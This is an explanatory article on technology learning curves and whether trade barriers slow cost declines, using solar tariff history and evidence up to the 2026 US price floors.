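# Do trade restrictions bend global technology cost curves? Evidence from solar, batteries, telecom and chips, and what it means for AI forecasting

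## What is a technology cost curve, and what would bend it?

A technology cost curve relates the unit cost of a product to the total number of units ever made. Engineers and economists also call it a learning curve or an experience curve. For many goods, unit cost falls by roughly the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Forecasters extend these curves to estimate what solar panels, batteries or computer chips will cost in ten or twenty years, and governments cite them when they subsidise a young industry in the hope of making its product cheap.

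Over the past fifteen years, governments have also taxed, restricted or banned trade in several of these products, and since October 2022 the United States has limited the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Such measures can clearly raise the price some buyers pay. It is harder to say whether they also change how fast a technology gets cheaper, and the answer depends on what makes costs fall.

### Wright's law

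The pattern is named after Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer who published it in 1936. The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives the history in *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000). Wright plotted the cost of labour, purchased parts and raw materials against the number of aircraft built, on logarithmic axes, and got a straight line for each, with its own slope. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow turned this into a general hypothesis about technical change. Later in the decade the Boston Consulting Group extended it from the inputs of one factory to the whole cost of delivering a product, including advertising. According to Thompson's *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012), the firm told clients that costs fell by 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative output and would keep falling without limit. Thompson accepts the regularity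 but thinks the direct evidence for learning by organisations is thin. Wright never called his result a learning curve, and two of his three explanations for it fit ordinary economies of scale just as well.

In symbols, Wright's law is

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit and b sets the steepness. Doubling production multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). Engineers still use the law in this form: *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants. A typical learning rate is 20%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. At that rate, as McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) note in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th. Ten doublings,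 roughly a thousandfold increase in production, bring cost down to about 11% of where it started.

A simpler forecasting method ignores production and assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) calls this Moore's law and compares it with Wright's law on 51 products and technologies. The two tend to forecast about equally well because, when cumulative production grows at a steady rate, it doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed fall per doubling is also a fixed fall per year. If cumulative production doubles every two years, for example, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is a 10.6% fall per year, and nobody can tell from the cost data alone which rule is at work.

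Wright's law and the time trend give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose a trade restriction slows the market so that cumulative production doubles every three years instead of every two. Under Wright's law the annual fall in cost drops to 7.2%; under the time trend it stays at 10.6%. The argument that a trade barrier slows progress by shrinking the market therefore relies on Wright's law, and on production causing the fall in cost rather than just accompanying it. Lafond and colleagues attach the same condition to any use of the law for policy.

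### Why making more might cost less

The causal reading has two problems. Cheaper goods sell more, so falling costs could be driving production. Costs may also fall for reasons unrelated to the product, such as advances in another industry. To avoid both problems, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American arms production in the Second World War, when battlefield needs rather than prices set demand. Output rose sharply and then fell, which helps separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Ford, for instance, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut output steeply by the next spring, yet the labour hours per car kept falling.

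A study of 152 monthly series on labour productivity and unit costs for more than 500 wartime military products attributes the fall in cost about equally to experience and to time. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, the version published in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2022, reports the same result. This is strong evidence that production lowers costs. If civilian goods behave like wartime ones, though, a trade barrier that works by shrinking the market can slow only the half of the decline that comes from production. That half is an average, and some products respond sharply to experience while others respond much less.

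None of this identifies the mechanism, and "learning" may be a poor name for it. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) studied why the cost of solar modules fell from about $29 to about $1 per watt between 1980 and 2012. They modeled the cost using physical quantities such as wafer area, silicon use, manufacturing yield and plant size, calculated how much each contributed to the decline, and assigned each contribution to a broader cause. Research and development accounted for 59% of the decline, economies of scale for 22% and practice on the factory floor for only 7%. They roughly estimated that at most 23% of the decline came from developments outside the solar industry, largely in semiconductors.

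The mix of causes matters for trade policy because each depends on the world market differently. A typical solar factory's annual output grew from 1 megawatt to 1,000 over those decades, and a factory that size needs enough customers to buy that much every year. Research results can spread through papers, licences or machines, but skills gained through practice mostly stay with the people who did the work.

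### Price is not cost

Firms rarely publish their costs, so most published curves track prices. Price and cost move together only in a settled market. The IEA, following the Boston Consulting Group, describes a typical cycle. A new product first sells below cost. Its maker then gains market power and lets the price fall more slowly than cost, by perhaps 10% or less with each doubling of cumulative production. The high margin attracts competitors until the price collapses, often by around 40% per doubling. Price and cost then fall in parallel.

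Brazilian ethanol went through nearly the whole cycle. Its price fell by 10% per doubling from 1978 to 1986, by 53% from 1987 to 1990 and by about 22% afterwards. The IEA considers this consistent with underlying costs falling by about 20% per doubling throughout, and it advises against drawing conclusions about cost from a kink in the price curve. Input prices also make cost trends harder to read. A shortage of purified silicon made its price surge between 2005 and 2008, in the middle of the long decline in solar costs.

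### The kinds of restriction

A tariff is a tax on imports. The share of it that shows up in the price buyers pay is called pass-through, and exporters who cut their prices to keep customers absorb the rest. A minimum import price bars imports from being sold below a set price. It raises prices much as a tariff does, but the exporter can keep the increase instead of paying it to the government. A local content rule gives a subsidy or market access only to goods made at least partly in a given country. When the rule restricts a subsidy, it works like a tariff on foreign goods equal to the subsidy they don't get.

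The other two restrictions limit quantity. A purchase ban forbids some or all buyers in a country from using goods from a named supplier or country of origin. Under an export control, a government forbids the sale of a technology to certain foreign buyers or requires a license for it. Paying more does not make the restricted product legally available, so the buyer's cost becomes that of the next-best product, smuggling, or doing without.

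### Four effects that look alike

The mildest effect is a regional price gap, a difference between prices inside a restricted market and prices elsewhere. A tariff with full pass-through creates such a gap, which Wright's law lets us measure in doublings of cumulative production. At a 20% learning rate, a 25% tariff cancels the price reduction from exactly one doubling, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Buyers behind the tariff therefore pay what outsiders paid when the world had made half as many units. If cumulative production doubles every three years, they stay three years behind.

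The penalty grows with the tariff, to about 1.8 doublings at 50% and 3.1 at 100%. It is also larger for technologies that improve slowly: at a 10% learning rate, the 25% tariff cancels 2.1 doublings. The tariff doesn't change the cost of making the product, though, and buyers catch up at once if the government lifts it.

A level shift is a one-time rise or fall in cost, after which cost keeps declining at the old rate. Moving production from a cheap location to an expensive one, for instance, could cause a rise. Costs would then stay above the old path by a constant percentage unless something reversed the shift.

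A slope change is a lasting change in the learning rate, and "bending the curve" should refer to this. The error in a forecast based on the old rate compounds with each doubling. If the learning rate drops from 20% to 15%, cost after ten doublings is 83% higher than the old curve implied.

It's not easy to see how a trade barrier would change the slope of a cost curve. McNerney and colleagues offer one of the few theories of what determines the slope. They model a technology as a set of interacting parts, whose makers try random changes and keep those that lower the combined cost of the parts affected. Cost then falls as a power law, with b = 1/(γd), where d is the number of parts that each change disturbs and γ measures how hard it is to find a better part. A γd of 3 gives a learning rate of about 20%. The formula doesn't include market size or the number of producers. If a restriction halved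 the number of improvements that firms attempt per unit they make, cost in this model would end up higher by a constant factor, which is a level shift. To change the slope, the restriction would have to push firms onto a different design with more interdependent parts. The model is very simple, so this result is only suggestive.

The remaining effect of a restriction is lost sales volume, which delays progress along the curve without changing the curve itself. Faster sales growth has the opposite effect. The IEA's book projected that solar modules would compete with fossil fuels around 2025 if sales grew 15% a year, and by 2015 if they grew twice as fast. Both projections used the same curve and required the same cumulative production, about 200 gigawatts. Lost volume can therefore look like a bend when cost is plotted against time, but it doesn't show up when cost is plotted against cumulative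 production.

Trade restrictions usually have a small effect on global costs through lost production. If a restriction permanently removed a tenth of world output, cumulative production would eventually be a tenth lower, and at a 20% learning rate costs would be about 3% higher than without the restriction. If cumulative production doubles every three years, that delays cost declines by less than six months.

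### When each bloc learns alone

The effects are much larger if a trade barrier also stops blocs from learning from each other's production. If a bloc learns only from its own share s of world production X, its cost is a × (sX)^(−b), which is s^(−b) times what it would be if it learned from all world production. The table gives this multiple.

| Bloc's share of world production | 10% learning rate | 20% learning rate | 30% learning rate |
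|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 1/2 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 1/4 | 1.23 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 1/10 | 1.42 | 2.10 | 3.27 |

The split raises costs almost entirely for the smaller bloc. At a 20% learning rate, a bloc with nine tenths of production pays about 3% more than it would without the split, while the bloc with the remaining tenth pays about 2.1 times as much.

This is still a level shift. As long as the blocs' shares of world production stay constant, each bloc's output doubles whenever world output does, and both keep learning at the old rate. If the shares change, the measured learning rate depends on whose output is counted. A bloc whose output doubles once for every two world doublings would appear to learn at 10.6% when measured against world output, even though it still learns at 20% from its own. The choice also affects estimates from real data. The IEA reports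 that the cost of electricity from efficient gas plants fell by 10% per doubling of world output in the 1990s, but by only 4% per doubling of output within the European Union, where gas power had started from a much smaller base.

The formula also assumes that the blocs have always been separate, whereas in a real split each bloc would keep the experience it shared with the others. For example, a bloc might account for a tenth of new production, inherit the whole world's experience, and then learn only from its own production, with costs falling 20% each time its cumulative experience doubles. During the next doubling of cumulative world production, its cost would fall by only 3%. It would fall by 5% during the doubling after that and by 8% during the third, and the rate would keep rising towards 20% as the inherited experience became a smaller share of the total. For many years, a level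 shift in progress would therefore look much like a bent curve.

Helveston, He and Davidson (2022), in *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*, simulated a gradual split of this kind using real data. They estimated learning rates for solar modules in China, Germany and the United States and held those rates fixed. They then assumed that from 2006 (2007 for China) each country learned less and less from foreign installations, until after ten years it learned only from its own. Simulated module prices in 2020 were 54% higher in China, 83% higher in Germany and 107% higher in the United States. In the corrected version of the paper, a similar split starting in 2020 would leave prices 20–30% higher by 2030.

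These figures measure what a split would cost, but they are not evidence that tariffs cause one, because the model assumes the split and leaves out the actual tariffs. It also assumes the split would not change annual installations. According to the paper, part of China's progress may have come from economies of scale that American and German manufacturers lacked. If those manufacturers would have reached a similar scale by supplying their home markets, the model may overstate the savings from global trade.

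Splitting the curve can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making fragmentation seem to lower the cost of progress. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) compares shared and separate curves for electrolysers, the machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen, at a base learning rate of 20%. Halving the price of one Western type from $600 to $300 per kilowatt would take about $60 billion of cumulative spending on the shared curve and about $3 billion on separate curves. The gap arises because every curve starts from today's price, and a smaller installed base doubles sooner. This type has about 1 gigawatt installed, against roughly 24 for all types together. The split-market formula instead keeps the first-unit cost fixed and accounts for how much experience the bloc has missed. Atouife and Jenkins conclude that reaching a given cost in every region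 takes much more total production when the regions learn separately.

### Whether knowledge crosses the border

The split-market case depends on the assumption that knowledge stops crossing the border when goods do, but knowledge can still cross in other ways. Atouife and Jenkins list the ways know-how travels between Western and Chinese manufacturers: engineers who change jobs, joint ventures, technology licences, makers of factory equipment who sell to both sides, and investment in foreign plants. Such exchanges helped solar costs fall in the early 2000s. However, trade may itself carry knowledge. *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025) models spillovers between regions as stronger when trade is freer, which implies that even an ordinary tariff would weaken them.

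Open trade does not guarantee shared learning either. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) identifies conditions under which competing firms prefer to learn separately, even though pooling their experience might serve everyone better. Older evidence on learning spillovers is mixed. In their wartime study, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite one study that found strong spillovers between memory chip firms in different countries and another that found only mild spillovers between shipyards.

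So the type of restriction probably matters more than its severity. A tariff on finished panels leaves every route on Atouife and Jenkins's list open. A local content rule may widen one of them, if foreign firms respond by building plants inside the protected market. An export control on manufacturing equipment closes a route directly, and limits on joint ventures, foreign investment or the hiring of foreign engineers close others. Atouife and Jenkins do not settle whether closing enough of these routes would lower the learning rate itself as well as divide the experience.

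## How can one tell a bent cost curve from ordinary price swings?

A technology's price often strays from its long-run trend by more than a year's progress. In the 41 years of data that Lafond and colleagues use, the price of solar modules fell by about 12 log points a year on average, but the random shock in a typical year was 14.5 log points. (A log point is a hundredth of a natural logarithm, which is close to one per cent for small changes.) With shocks this large, three or four years of data can appear to show a slowdown or an acceleration even if the trend has not changed.

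### How far forecasts miss

Lafond and colleagues write Wright's law in terms of yearly changes. The change in the logarithm of cost equals −b times the change in the logarithm of cumulative production, plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so a price that ends one year 15% too high starts the next year from there and has no tendency to return to the old line. If production grows steadily, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is then

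σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of the yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the slope. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from the error in the estimated slope, which matters more the further ahead one looks.

To test this, they fitted the law to six years of data at a time for 51 technologies and forecast up to 20 years ahead, treating future production as known. The errors were about as large as the theory predicted once they allowed for some correlation between one year's shock and the next, which raises the variance by roughly 37%.

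The formula gives wide ranges for solar modules. If cumulative production keeps growing at its historical rate of about 37% a year, the central forecast is that the price will fall to 30% of today's level in ten years, with a 95% interval of 9% to 97%.

Forecasts for a single factory are not much better. Johnstone (2022), in *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves*, quotes an earlier review that found errors of about ±25% in forecasts of labour hours, even under the best conditions, where one plant made an almost identical product in large lots without a break. Johnstone's main explanation is that learning curves are often not straight on logarithmic scales over a product's whole life.

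### How long a bend would take to show

Suppose cumulative production grows by 25%, or 22.3 log points, a year. Cost then falls by 7.2 log points a year at a 20% learning rate (b = 0.322) and by 5.2 at a 15% rate (b = 0.234). A trade restriction that lowered the learning rate from 20% to 15% would therefore slow the yearly decline by only about 2 log points.

After n years the gap between the old path and the new one is 0.0195 × n. Meanwhile yearly shocks of 0.15, about the figure for solar, have added up to noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 × √n. The bend becomes visible at the usual 95% level when the gap is 1.96 times the noise:

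n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.0195)² ≈ 227 years

Even after 227 years, the test would detect a real bend only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 460 years. Detection takes less time when the bend is larger or the technology has smaller yearly price shocks. The table repeats the calculation for larger falls in the learning rate and for a yearly shock of 0.05, about what Lafond and colleagues find for several industrial chemicals.

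| Learning rate falls from 20% to | Years needed, yearly shock 0.15 | Years needed, yearly shock 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 227 | 25 |
| 10% | 60 | 7 |
| 0% | 17 | 2 |

So if learning stopped altogether, a price series as noisy as solar's would need about 17 years to show it.

One of the calculation's generous assumptions is that the starting slope, b, is known. In practice it has to be estimated, and 41 years of solar data determine it only to within about ±0.13, while the bend changes it by 0.09. With that much uncertainty about the old slope, the bend would usually fall short of the 95% level however long the new data ran.

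The calculation also assumes that the date of the bend is known. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews tests for a break at an unknown date. These tests require stronger evidence, because searching enough dates will turn up one that looks like a break by chance. Correlated shocks would lengthen the wait too. At the average correlation in the 51 technologies, the wait would rise from 227 years to about 310, though solar's own shocks show almost no correlation.

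The most important assumption is that shocks accumulate. If they were temporary deviations around a fixed line, the bend would be detectable in about nine years in a series with the same noise. Lafond and colleagues ran several checks that favour accumulation for most of their technologies, but they say they did not test it rigorously. Solar's yearly changes also suggest accumulation, because temporary shocks would tend to produce a rebound after an unusually bad year, and the correlation between successive changes is near zero. Some shocks do reverse, as the silicon shortage of 2005–2008 did, so detecting a bend may take less than two centuries, but it would almost certainly take more than nine years.

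A bend can therefore be large enough to matter and still go undetected. At this rate of growth, the extra 83% of cost from ten doublings takes 31 years to build up, and by then the standard deviation of the accumulated noise is larger than that gap. A world price that stays close to its old line through a decade of tariffs doesn't show whether the curve has bent, because this would often happen with either an unbent curve or a moderately bent one.

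Kinks in a cost curve are equally weak evidence. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, fitted straight segments to the cost curves of eight energy technologies. Five of the curves, including those for fluorescent lighting and installed solar systems, bent downwards, and the study links each bend at least partly to government deployment programmes. The programmes may well have helped, but accumulating shocks also produce runs of good and bad years that look like segments with different slopes, and a government programme is usually easy to find near a kink.

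### What else moves the price

Some of the noise has identifiable causes, and several of them tend to turn up at the same time as trade restrictions.

Price swings caused by input shortages are the simplest to account for. Analysts can add the price of an important input to the cost equation, as Helveston and colleagues do with purified silicon in their solar model, but this adjusts only for the inputs they include.

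Overcapacity and price wars push prices below the trend, sometimes below cost. According to the website Human Progress, an industry roadmap compiled by 38 companies and research institutes puts the learning rate for solar modules from 1976 to 2025 at 26%, up from 24.9% in its 15th edition. Overcapacity and intense competition had caused prices to fall sharply in 2023 and 2024, and those two years were probably enough to raise the fifty-year average by about a percentage point. If a government had imposed a tariff in 2022, the world price series would have made it look as though tariffs speed up learning.

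Price alone doesn't show a tariff's effect, because subsidies often accompany tariffs or prompt them. A subsidy to buyers supports demand and can raise the price of solar panels, whereas a subsidy to manufacturers lowers it. The American duties on Chinese solar products that began in 2012 were partly a response to Chinese subsidies, and the rates varied by firm accordingly. Over the same years, a federal tax credit paid 30% of the upfront cost of American solar systems. More recently, the United States kept its tariffs while also paying firms to make panels at home.

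Exchange rates matter because no single world market price exists. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), a widely used series that starts in 1975, combines three sources. From 2010, it uses benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe, converted into constant US dollars. If the euro fell by 10% and European prices in euros stayed the same, the series would show a 10% drop, equal to about a year and a half of progress at a 20% learning rate and 25% growth. The effects of European trade measures would also show up in the series as changes in the world price.

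Price also affects production. Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues (2015) point out in *Bending the learning curve* that the usual way of estimating a learning rate assumes that cost has no effect on demand. When they dropped that assumption, their estimate of the learning rate for solar went up. A tariff complicates the estimate further because it raises the price and so reduces the production used to explain that price.

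### Comparing those exposed with those not exposed

Researchers have three main ways to learn more than they can from a world price series. The most direct is an event study, which compares firms or markets affected by a trade measure with unaffected ones, before and after the measure took effect. A silicon shortage raises prices in every market, so the comparison removes the shortage's effect.

*Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs* (Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues, 2026) uses this design twice. It tests whether tariffs pushed production abroad by comparing Chinese manufacturers that received their own duty rates with those that did not, mostly because they sold elsewhere. It examines prices by comparing the United States with nine other regional markets, quarter by quarter from 2010 to 2020. The price equation removes permanent differences between manufacturers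 and between markets, along with any changes common to all ten markets in the same quarter.

The design is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tariff. Gerarden and colleagues show that offshoring by the two groups of Chinese firms did move in parallel before the tariffs, but nobody can test whether it would have continued to without them. The tariff must also leave the unexposed group unaffected, which is doubtful for solar panels because those kept out of the United States may be sold elsewhere at a discount. The measured gap would then overstate the rise in American prices.

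The result's uncertainty is also hard to measure with only one exposed market and nine comparisons. For the 2014 tariffs, the conventional calculation on market averages gives a p-value that rounds to zero. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeated resampling, gives 0.27 for the same estimate. Gerarden and colleagues call their confidence intervals suggestive and know of no method that is valid with so few markets.

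This kind of event study can measure a regional price gap, but its main limitation here is that it can't measure a change in the slope of the world cost curve. If tariffs slowed technical progress everywhere, prices would fall more slowly in all ten markets, and the equation would remove that slowdown along with the effects of silicon shortages.

### Modelling costs and choices

A structural model goes further by describing how firms and buyers make decisions, estimating that description from data, and then solving the model again without the tariff. Gerarden and colleagues start with demand, where they must separate the effect of price on sales from the effect of sales on price. To do this, they use changes in the prices of silver and aluminium. Both metals go into solar panels, but American solar demand barely affects their prices. Their preferred estimate is that a 1% higher panel price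 reduces American purchases by 1.44%.

Next they work out each firm's cost, which they can't observe. They assume that each firm chooses how much to ship while taking its rivals' shipments as given, which economists call Cournot competition. This gives

cost = price × (1 + market share / demand elasticity)

so a firm with a tenth of the market and an elasticity of −1.44 has a cost of about 93% of the price. Finally, they infer how costly each production location is from the way firms divide their output between countries. That step requires a number for how readily firms switch to a cheaper location, and they take it from earlier research.

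The model implies that American customs should have collected $1.40 billion in duties from the 2012 and 2014 cases over 2014–2020, close to the $1.43 billion the agency reported. This match is encouraging, but a model can fit such facts and still depend heavily on its assumptions about competition. Gerarden and colleagues estimate that pass-through averaged 0.44 for the 2014 tariffs and 0.67 for the 2018 tariffs. Wang and Houde (2026), in *The Incidence of the US-China Solar Trade War*, model the installers as well as the manufacturers and find a pass-through above one.

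The solar model of Gerarden and colleagues also can't show whether tariffs bent the curve, because they take industry-wide technical progress from the data and keep it the same when they simulate removing the tariffs. They do test whether a country's costs fall relative to American costs as its industry grows, but that test can't detect improvements shared by all countries. A model in which production lowers costs could estimate a tariff's effect on progress, but the estimate would depend on Wright's law being causal and on assumptions about whose production counts.

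### Simulating a different world

The third approach uses an estimated cost curve to compute what prices would have been under other conditions. It needs no unexposed group and can cover the whole world market, so it is the only one of the three that easily produces estimates for a global split in learning. Helveston and colleagues' simulation of a gradual split in solar learning is the best-known example.

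The simulation cannot be used to test whether a restriction changes learning rates, because it holds them fixed. The rates are also not very secure, since each country's curve is based on only about 15 annual prices. Helveston and colleagues estimate 20% for Germany, 26% for the United States and 33% for China, although buyers in all three countries bought from the same global industry. Subsidies or tariffs may explain some of that difference, but they say they lacked the data to separate these effects. Their confidence bands cover the uncertainty in the fitted curves, but not the chance that knowledge would have kept crossing borders anyway.

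Atouife and Jenkins distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty in their work on electrolysers. An analyst can handle uncertainty about the learning rate by running the model at several rates, as they do with 15%, 20% and 25%. Uncertainty about the structure, such as whether regions or product types learn together, calls for several different models, which they recommend running routinely. They also think the right structure may differ between parts of a single project. Makers of mass-produced parts can probably learn from output anywhere, while the cost of permits, construction and local labour depends more on experience in the country concerned. A simulation that splits all learning at the border would then exaggerate the harm to costs whose learning was never shared between countries.

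## Did tariffs on solar panels slow the fall in their cost?

American tariffs on solar panels have raised prices in the United States, but there is little evidence that they slowed the fall in cost elsewhere. The price of panels fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2020, although the United States had duties for most of that decade and the European Union had a minimum import price for about half of it. Chinese manufacturers built factories in countries the duties did not cover and kept selling to Americans at somewhat higher prices. The American price floors that took effect in December 2026 apply to imports from every country, so manufacturers cannot avoid them by moving production to another foreign country.

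### Fourteen years of trade measures

Most solar panels start as polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Factories cast it into ingots, slice the ingots into wafers, turn the wafers into cells that generate electricity, and join the cells into a panel, also called a module. A government can put a duty on any of these stages, and exporters have repeatedly avoided duties by using stages or countries that the duties didn't cover.

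Bernreuter's *US Section 232 solar import hurdles* traces the dispute to November 2011, when the US Department of Commerce opened a case against panels containing Chinese cells. The American subsidiary of SolarWorld, a German manufacturer, had requested it. The duties that followed in 2012 applied to Chinese cells even if they arrived inside a panel from another country, but Chinese firms could avoid them by putting Taiwanese cells into panels assembled in China. In 2014 the United States extended the duties to panels with Taiwanese cells and to all panels assembled in China.

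According to customs records that Gerarden and colleagues obtained, the government collected less than $10 million from the first duties in fiscal 2012 and 2013 combined. Receipts from the 2012 and 2014 duties reached $612 million in fiscal 2016, then fell to $58 million the next year. Chinese firms were moving production to Southeast Asia at the time, which probably explains much of the drop, although the government also revised individual firms' rates.

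The 2018 tariffs were broader. The United States put a 30% tariff on silicon cells and panels from nearly all major exporters. The rate fell by five percentage points a year, and the first 2.5 gigawatts of cells imported each year were exempt. The United States also put tariffs of up to 25% on a long list of Chinese goods, including solar products. President Biden extended the general solar tariff in 2022, and it expired in February 2026.

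In Europe, more than 20 companies led by SolarWorld filed a complaint against Chinese wafers, cells and panels in July 2012. From 2013 to 2018, the EU let Chinese exporters avoid its duties by selling at or above a minimum price. SolarWorld no longer exists, despite this protection. China also retaliated against American polysilicon. According to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026), the American share of world polysilicon capacity fell from 50% in 2005 to less than 2% in 2024, though the trade dispute was only one of several causes.

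Since then the United States has extended its duties to one country after another. Semafor's *US imposes new tariffs targeting China’s solar panel sector* (2026) describes Chinese manufacturers moving production between third countries to avoid American barriers. The latest duties cover cells from India, Indonesia and Laos and reach 249% for India (Ojha, 2026, *US finalises AD/CVD duties on solar cell imports*).

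In April 2026 China stopped refunding value-added tax on exported solar products. Unlike an American tariff, this raises the cost of supplying everyone outside China, and it doesn't favour any other country's exporters over another's.

The American measures in force since 4 December 2026 set minimum import prices of $21 per kilogram for polysilicon, $100 per kilogram for ingots and wafers, $0.22 per watt for cells and $0.38 per watt for modules. Importers also pay a 15% tariff on ingots, wafers, cells and modules, with a lower rate for the United Kingdom and a combined cap for several other allies. If an importer can document that the first independent sale in the United States will be at or above the minimum price, they pay the difference between the declared price and the minimum. Otherwise, they pay the full minimum price as a duty.

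Joule Post's *US Solar Module Price Floor Hits US$0.38 per Watt* (2026) gives the example of a module invoiced at $0.25 per watt. With the paperwork, the buyer pays another $0.13 to reach the floor and about $0.04 under the 15% tariff, for a total of roughly $0.42 before any other duties. Without the paperwork, the total is about $0.67. If the exporter raised the invoice to $0.38, the buyer would pay about $0.44, two cents more than in the first case, but the exporter would receive 13 cents more and the government 11 cents less. Much of the price increase may therefore go to foreign manufacturers, as it did under the European minimum price.

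### Prices inside and outside the United States

American module prices were rising well before the new floors took effect. PV Tech's *US solar module prices stabilise at US$0.28/W in November* (2025) uses quotes collected by Anza, an American solar data company. S&P Global reports a steeper rise for high-efficiency modules, with delivery and duty included. pv magazine's *U.S. assembled solar module prices steady at $0.30/W* (2026) covers modules assembled in American factories, and Anza (2026) compares imported modules before and after the August proclamation that announced the floors. pv magazine's *Section 232 tariffs push U.S. module prices to 2023 levels* (2026) reports a spot price from Intertek CEA, an advisory firm.

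| Period | US price per watt | What the price covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about $0.25 | all modules | PV Tech |
| November 2025 | about $0.28 | all modules | PV Tech |
| November 2025 | $0.336 | high-efficiency modules, duty paid | S&P Global |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $0.30 | modules assembled in the US, median | pv magazine |
| Before the August 2026 proclamation | $0.27 | imported modules, median | Anza |
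| Quoted in September 2026 for delivery after 4 December | $0.38 | imported modules, median | Anza |
| After the August 2026 proclamation | about $0.46 | imported and domestic modules, spot | pv magazine |

The Center on Global Energy Policy's *New US Tariffs on Solar Products Establish Price Floors* (2026) takes its 2025 prices outside the United States from the International Renewable Energy Agency. Modules in Europe cost between $0.07 and $0.25 per watt, depending on the type, so only the most expensive cost as much as the average module in the United States. Cells averaged $0.058 per watt worldwide.

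The cell price gives the cleanest comparison because it is a single average. The American floor of $0.22 is 3.8 times that average. At the 26% learning rate in the industry's roadmap, this gap offsets the price decline from about 4.4 doublings of cumulative production. That probably overstates how far American buyers have fallen behind, since overcapacity has pushed world prices below their trend, but the gap is far larger than any the earlier tariffs produced.

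The median quoted price of imported modules in the US rose by more than 40% in a few weeks, but where Anza could compare the same product on the same contract terms, the increase was about 15%. The rest of the rise in the median presumably reflects which suppliers had set new prices by then. *US solar module inventories hit record as prices ease ahead of tariffs* (2026) also describes heavy stockpiling by buyers in the third quarter. While those stocks last, the average price that American developers pay will be lower than the price of a new import.

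Intertek CEA expects the price to settle at around $0.30 as assembly moves into the United States. A foreign firm can sell cells to an American assembler at the $0.22 floor, take its profit there, and accept a thin margin on the finished module. American assembly capacity is on course to reach about twice annual demand by the end of 2027, which should keep margins low. The Center on Global Energy Policy describes American module output as far short of demand, but Spector (2026), in *Trump launched big new solar tariffs. Here’s what it means*, calls the country self-sufficient in modules. They may disagree partly because one counts factory capacity and the other counts actual output. Either way, the United States still imports nearly all its ingots and wafers and most of its cells.

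The effect of American policy on world solar panel prices is not clear from 2026 data. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026), prices outside China fell in July on weak demand. Manufacturers raised their asking prices in August as costs in China went up, but there was no broad recovery by the end of September. Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October* that European prices rose that month after two months of falls. By early December, prices were rising in most major markets despite continuing oversupply, according to *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026). The end of China's tax refund, more expensive inputs and American stockpiling could each have contributed. The Our World in Data series uses European prices, so it will record the loss of the refund as a rise in the world price.

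### What the tariffs did between 2012 and 2020

The best evidence on the earlier tariffs comes from Gerarden and colleagues. They use quarterly IHS Markit data on 32 manufacturers from 2010 to 2020, which show how much each firm produced in each country and how much it shipped to the United States. The data do not show which factory each of those shipments came from, so the researchers use a model to infer this from each firm's costs and tariffs.

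Chinese firms made 5% of their panels outside China in 2012 and 20% by 2019, mostly in Southeast Asia. In the event study, Chinese firms exposed to American duties became more likely than other Chinese firms to have a factory abroad, and the gap opened mainly after the 2014 duties. Exposed firms may have been larger to begin with, but the result holds among firms of similar size. It also holds when the comparison group is non-Chinese firms. This makes it hard to attribute the move to anything other than the duties, such as rising Chinese wages.

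US panel prices rose relative to those in nine other regional markets. The 2012 duties had almost no effect, but the gap was about 10% after the 2014 duties and about 20% after the 2018 tariffs. For 2018 onwards, comparing individual manufacturers' prices across markets gives a gap of 17%, and comparing market averages gives 25%. Only the 17% estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero under the bootstrap test (p = 0.01, against 0.20 for the other).

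The nine comparison markets include Europe, where the EU set a minimum import price for much of the period. This would have raised European prices, making the American gap look smaller before 2018 and making it appear to grow when the minimum price ended that year. The bias is probably small, because even a 20% increase in European prices would have raised the nine-market average by only about 2%.

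The model's estimates imply that a panel made in China cost about two thirds as much to produce as one made in the United States, and a panel made in other countries, mostly in Asia, about three quarters as much. Moving production out of China therefore raised its cost by about an eighth. This was less than the duty for most firms, which made moving attractive. At a 20% learning rate, an increase of an eighth offsets the savings from about half a doubling of cumulative production. The increase was a one-time shift in the level of costs, and it affected only the panels that firms made outside China for the American market.

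After 2018, when the tariffs covered nearly all exporters, American factories could compete on cost. Foreign firms opened plants in the United States to assemble panels, using cells imported under the duty-free quota. Production by firms already in the country mostly kept falling. The tariffs expanded panel assembly but did not increase the production of cells and wafers, where much of the engineering in silicon solar takes place.

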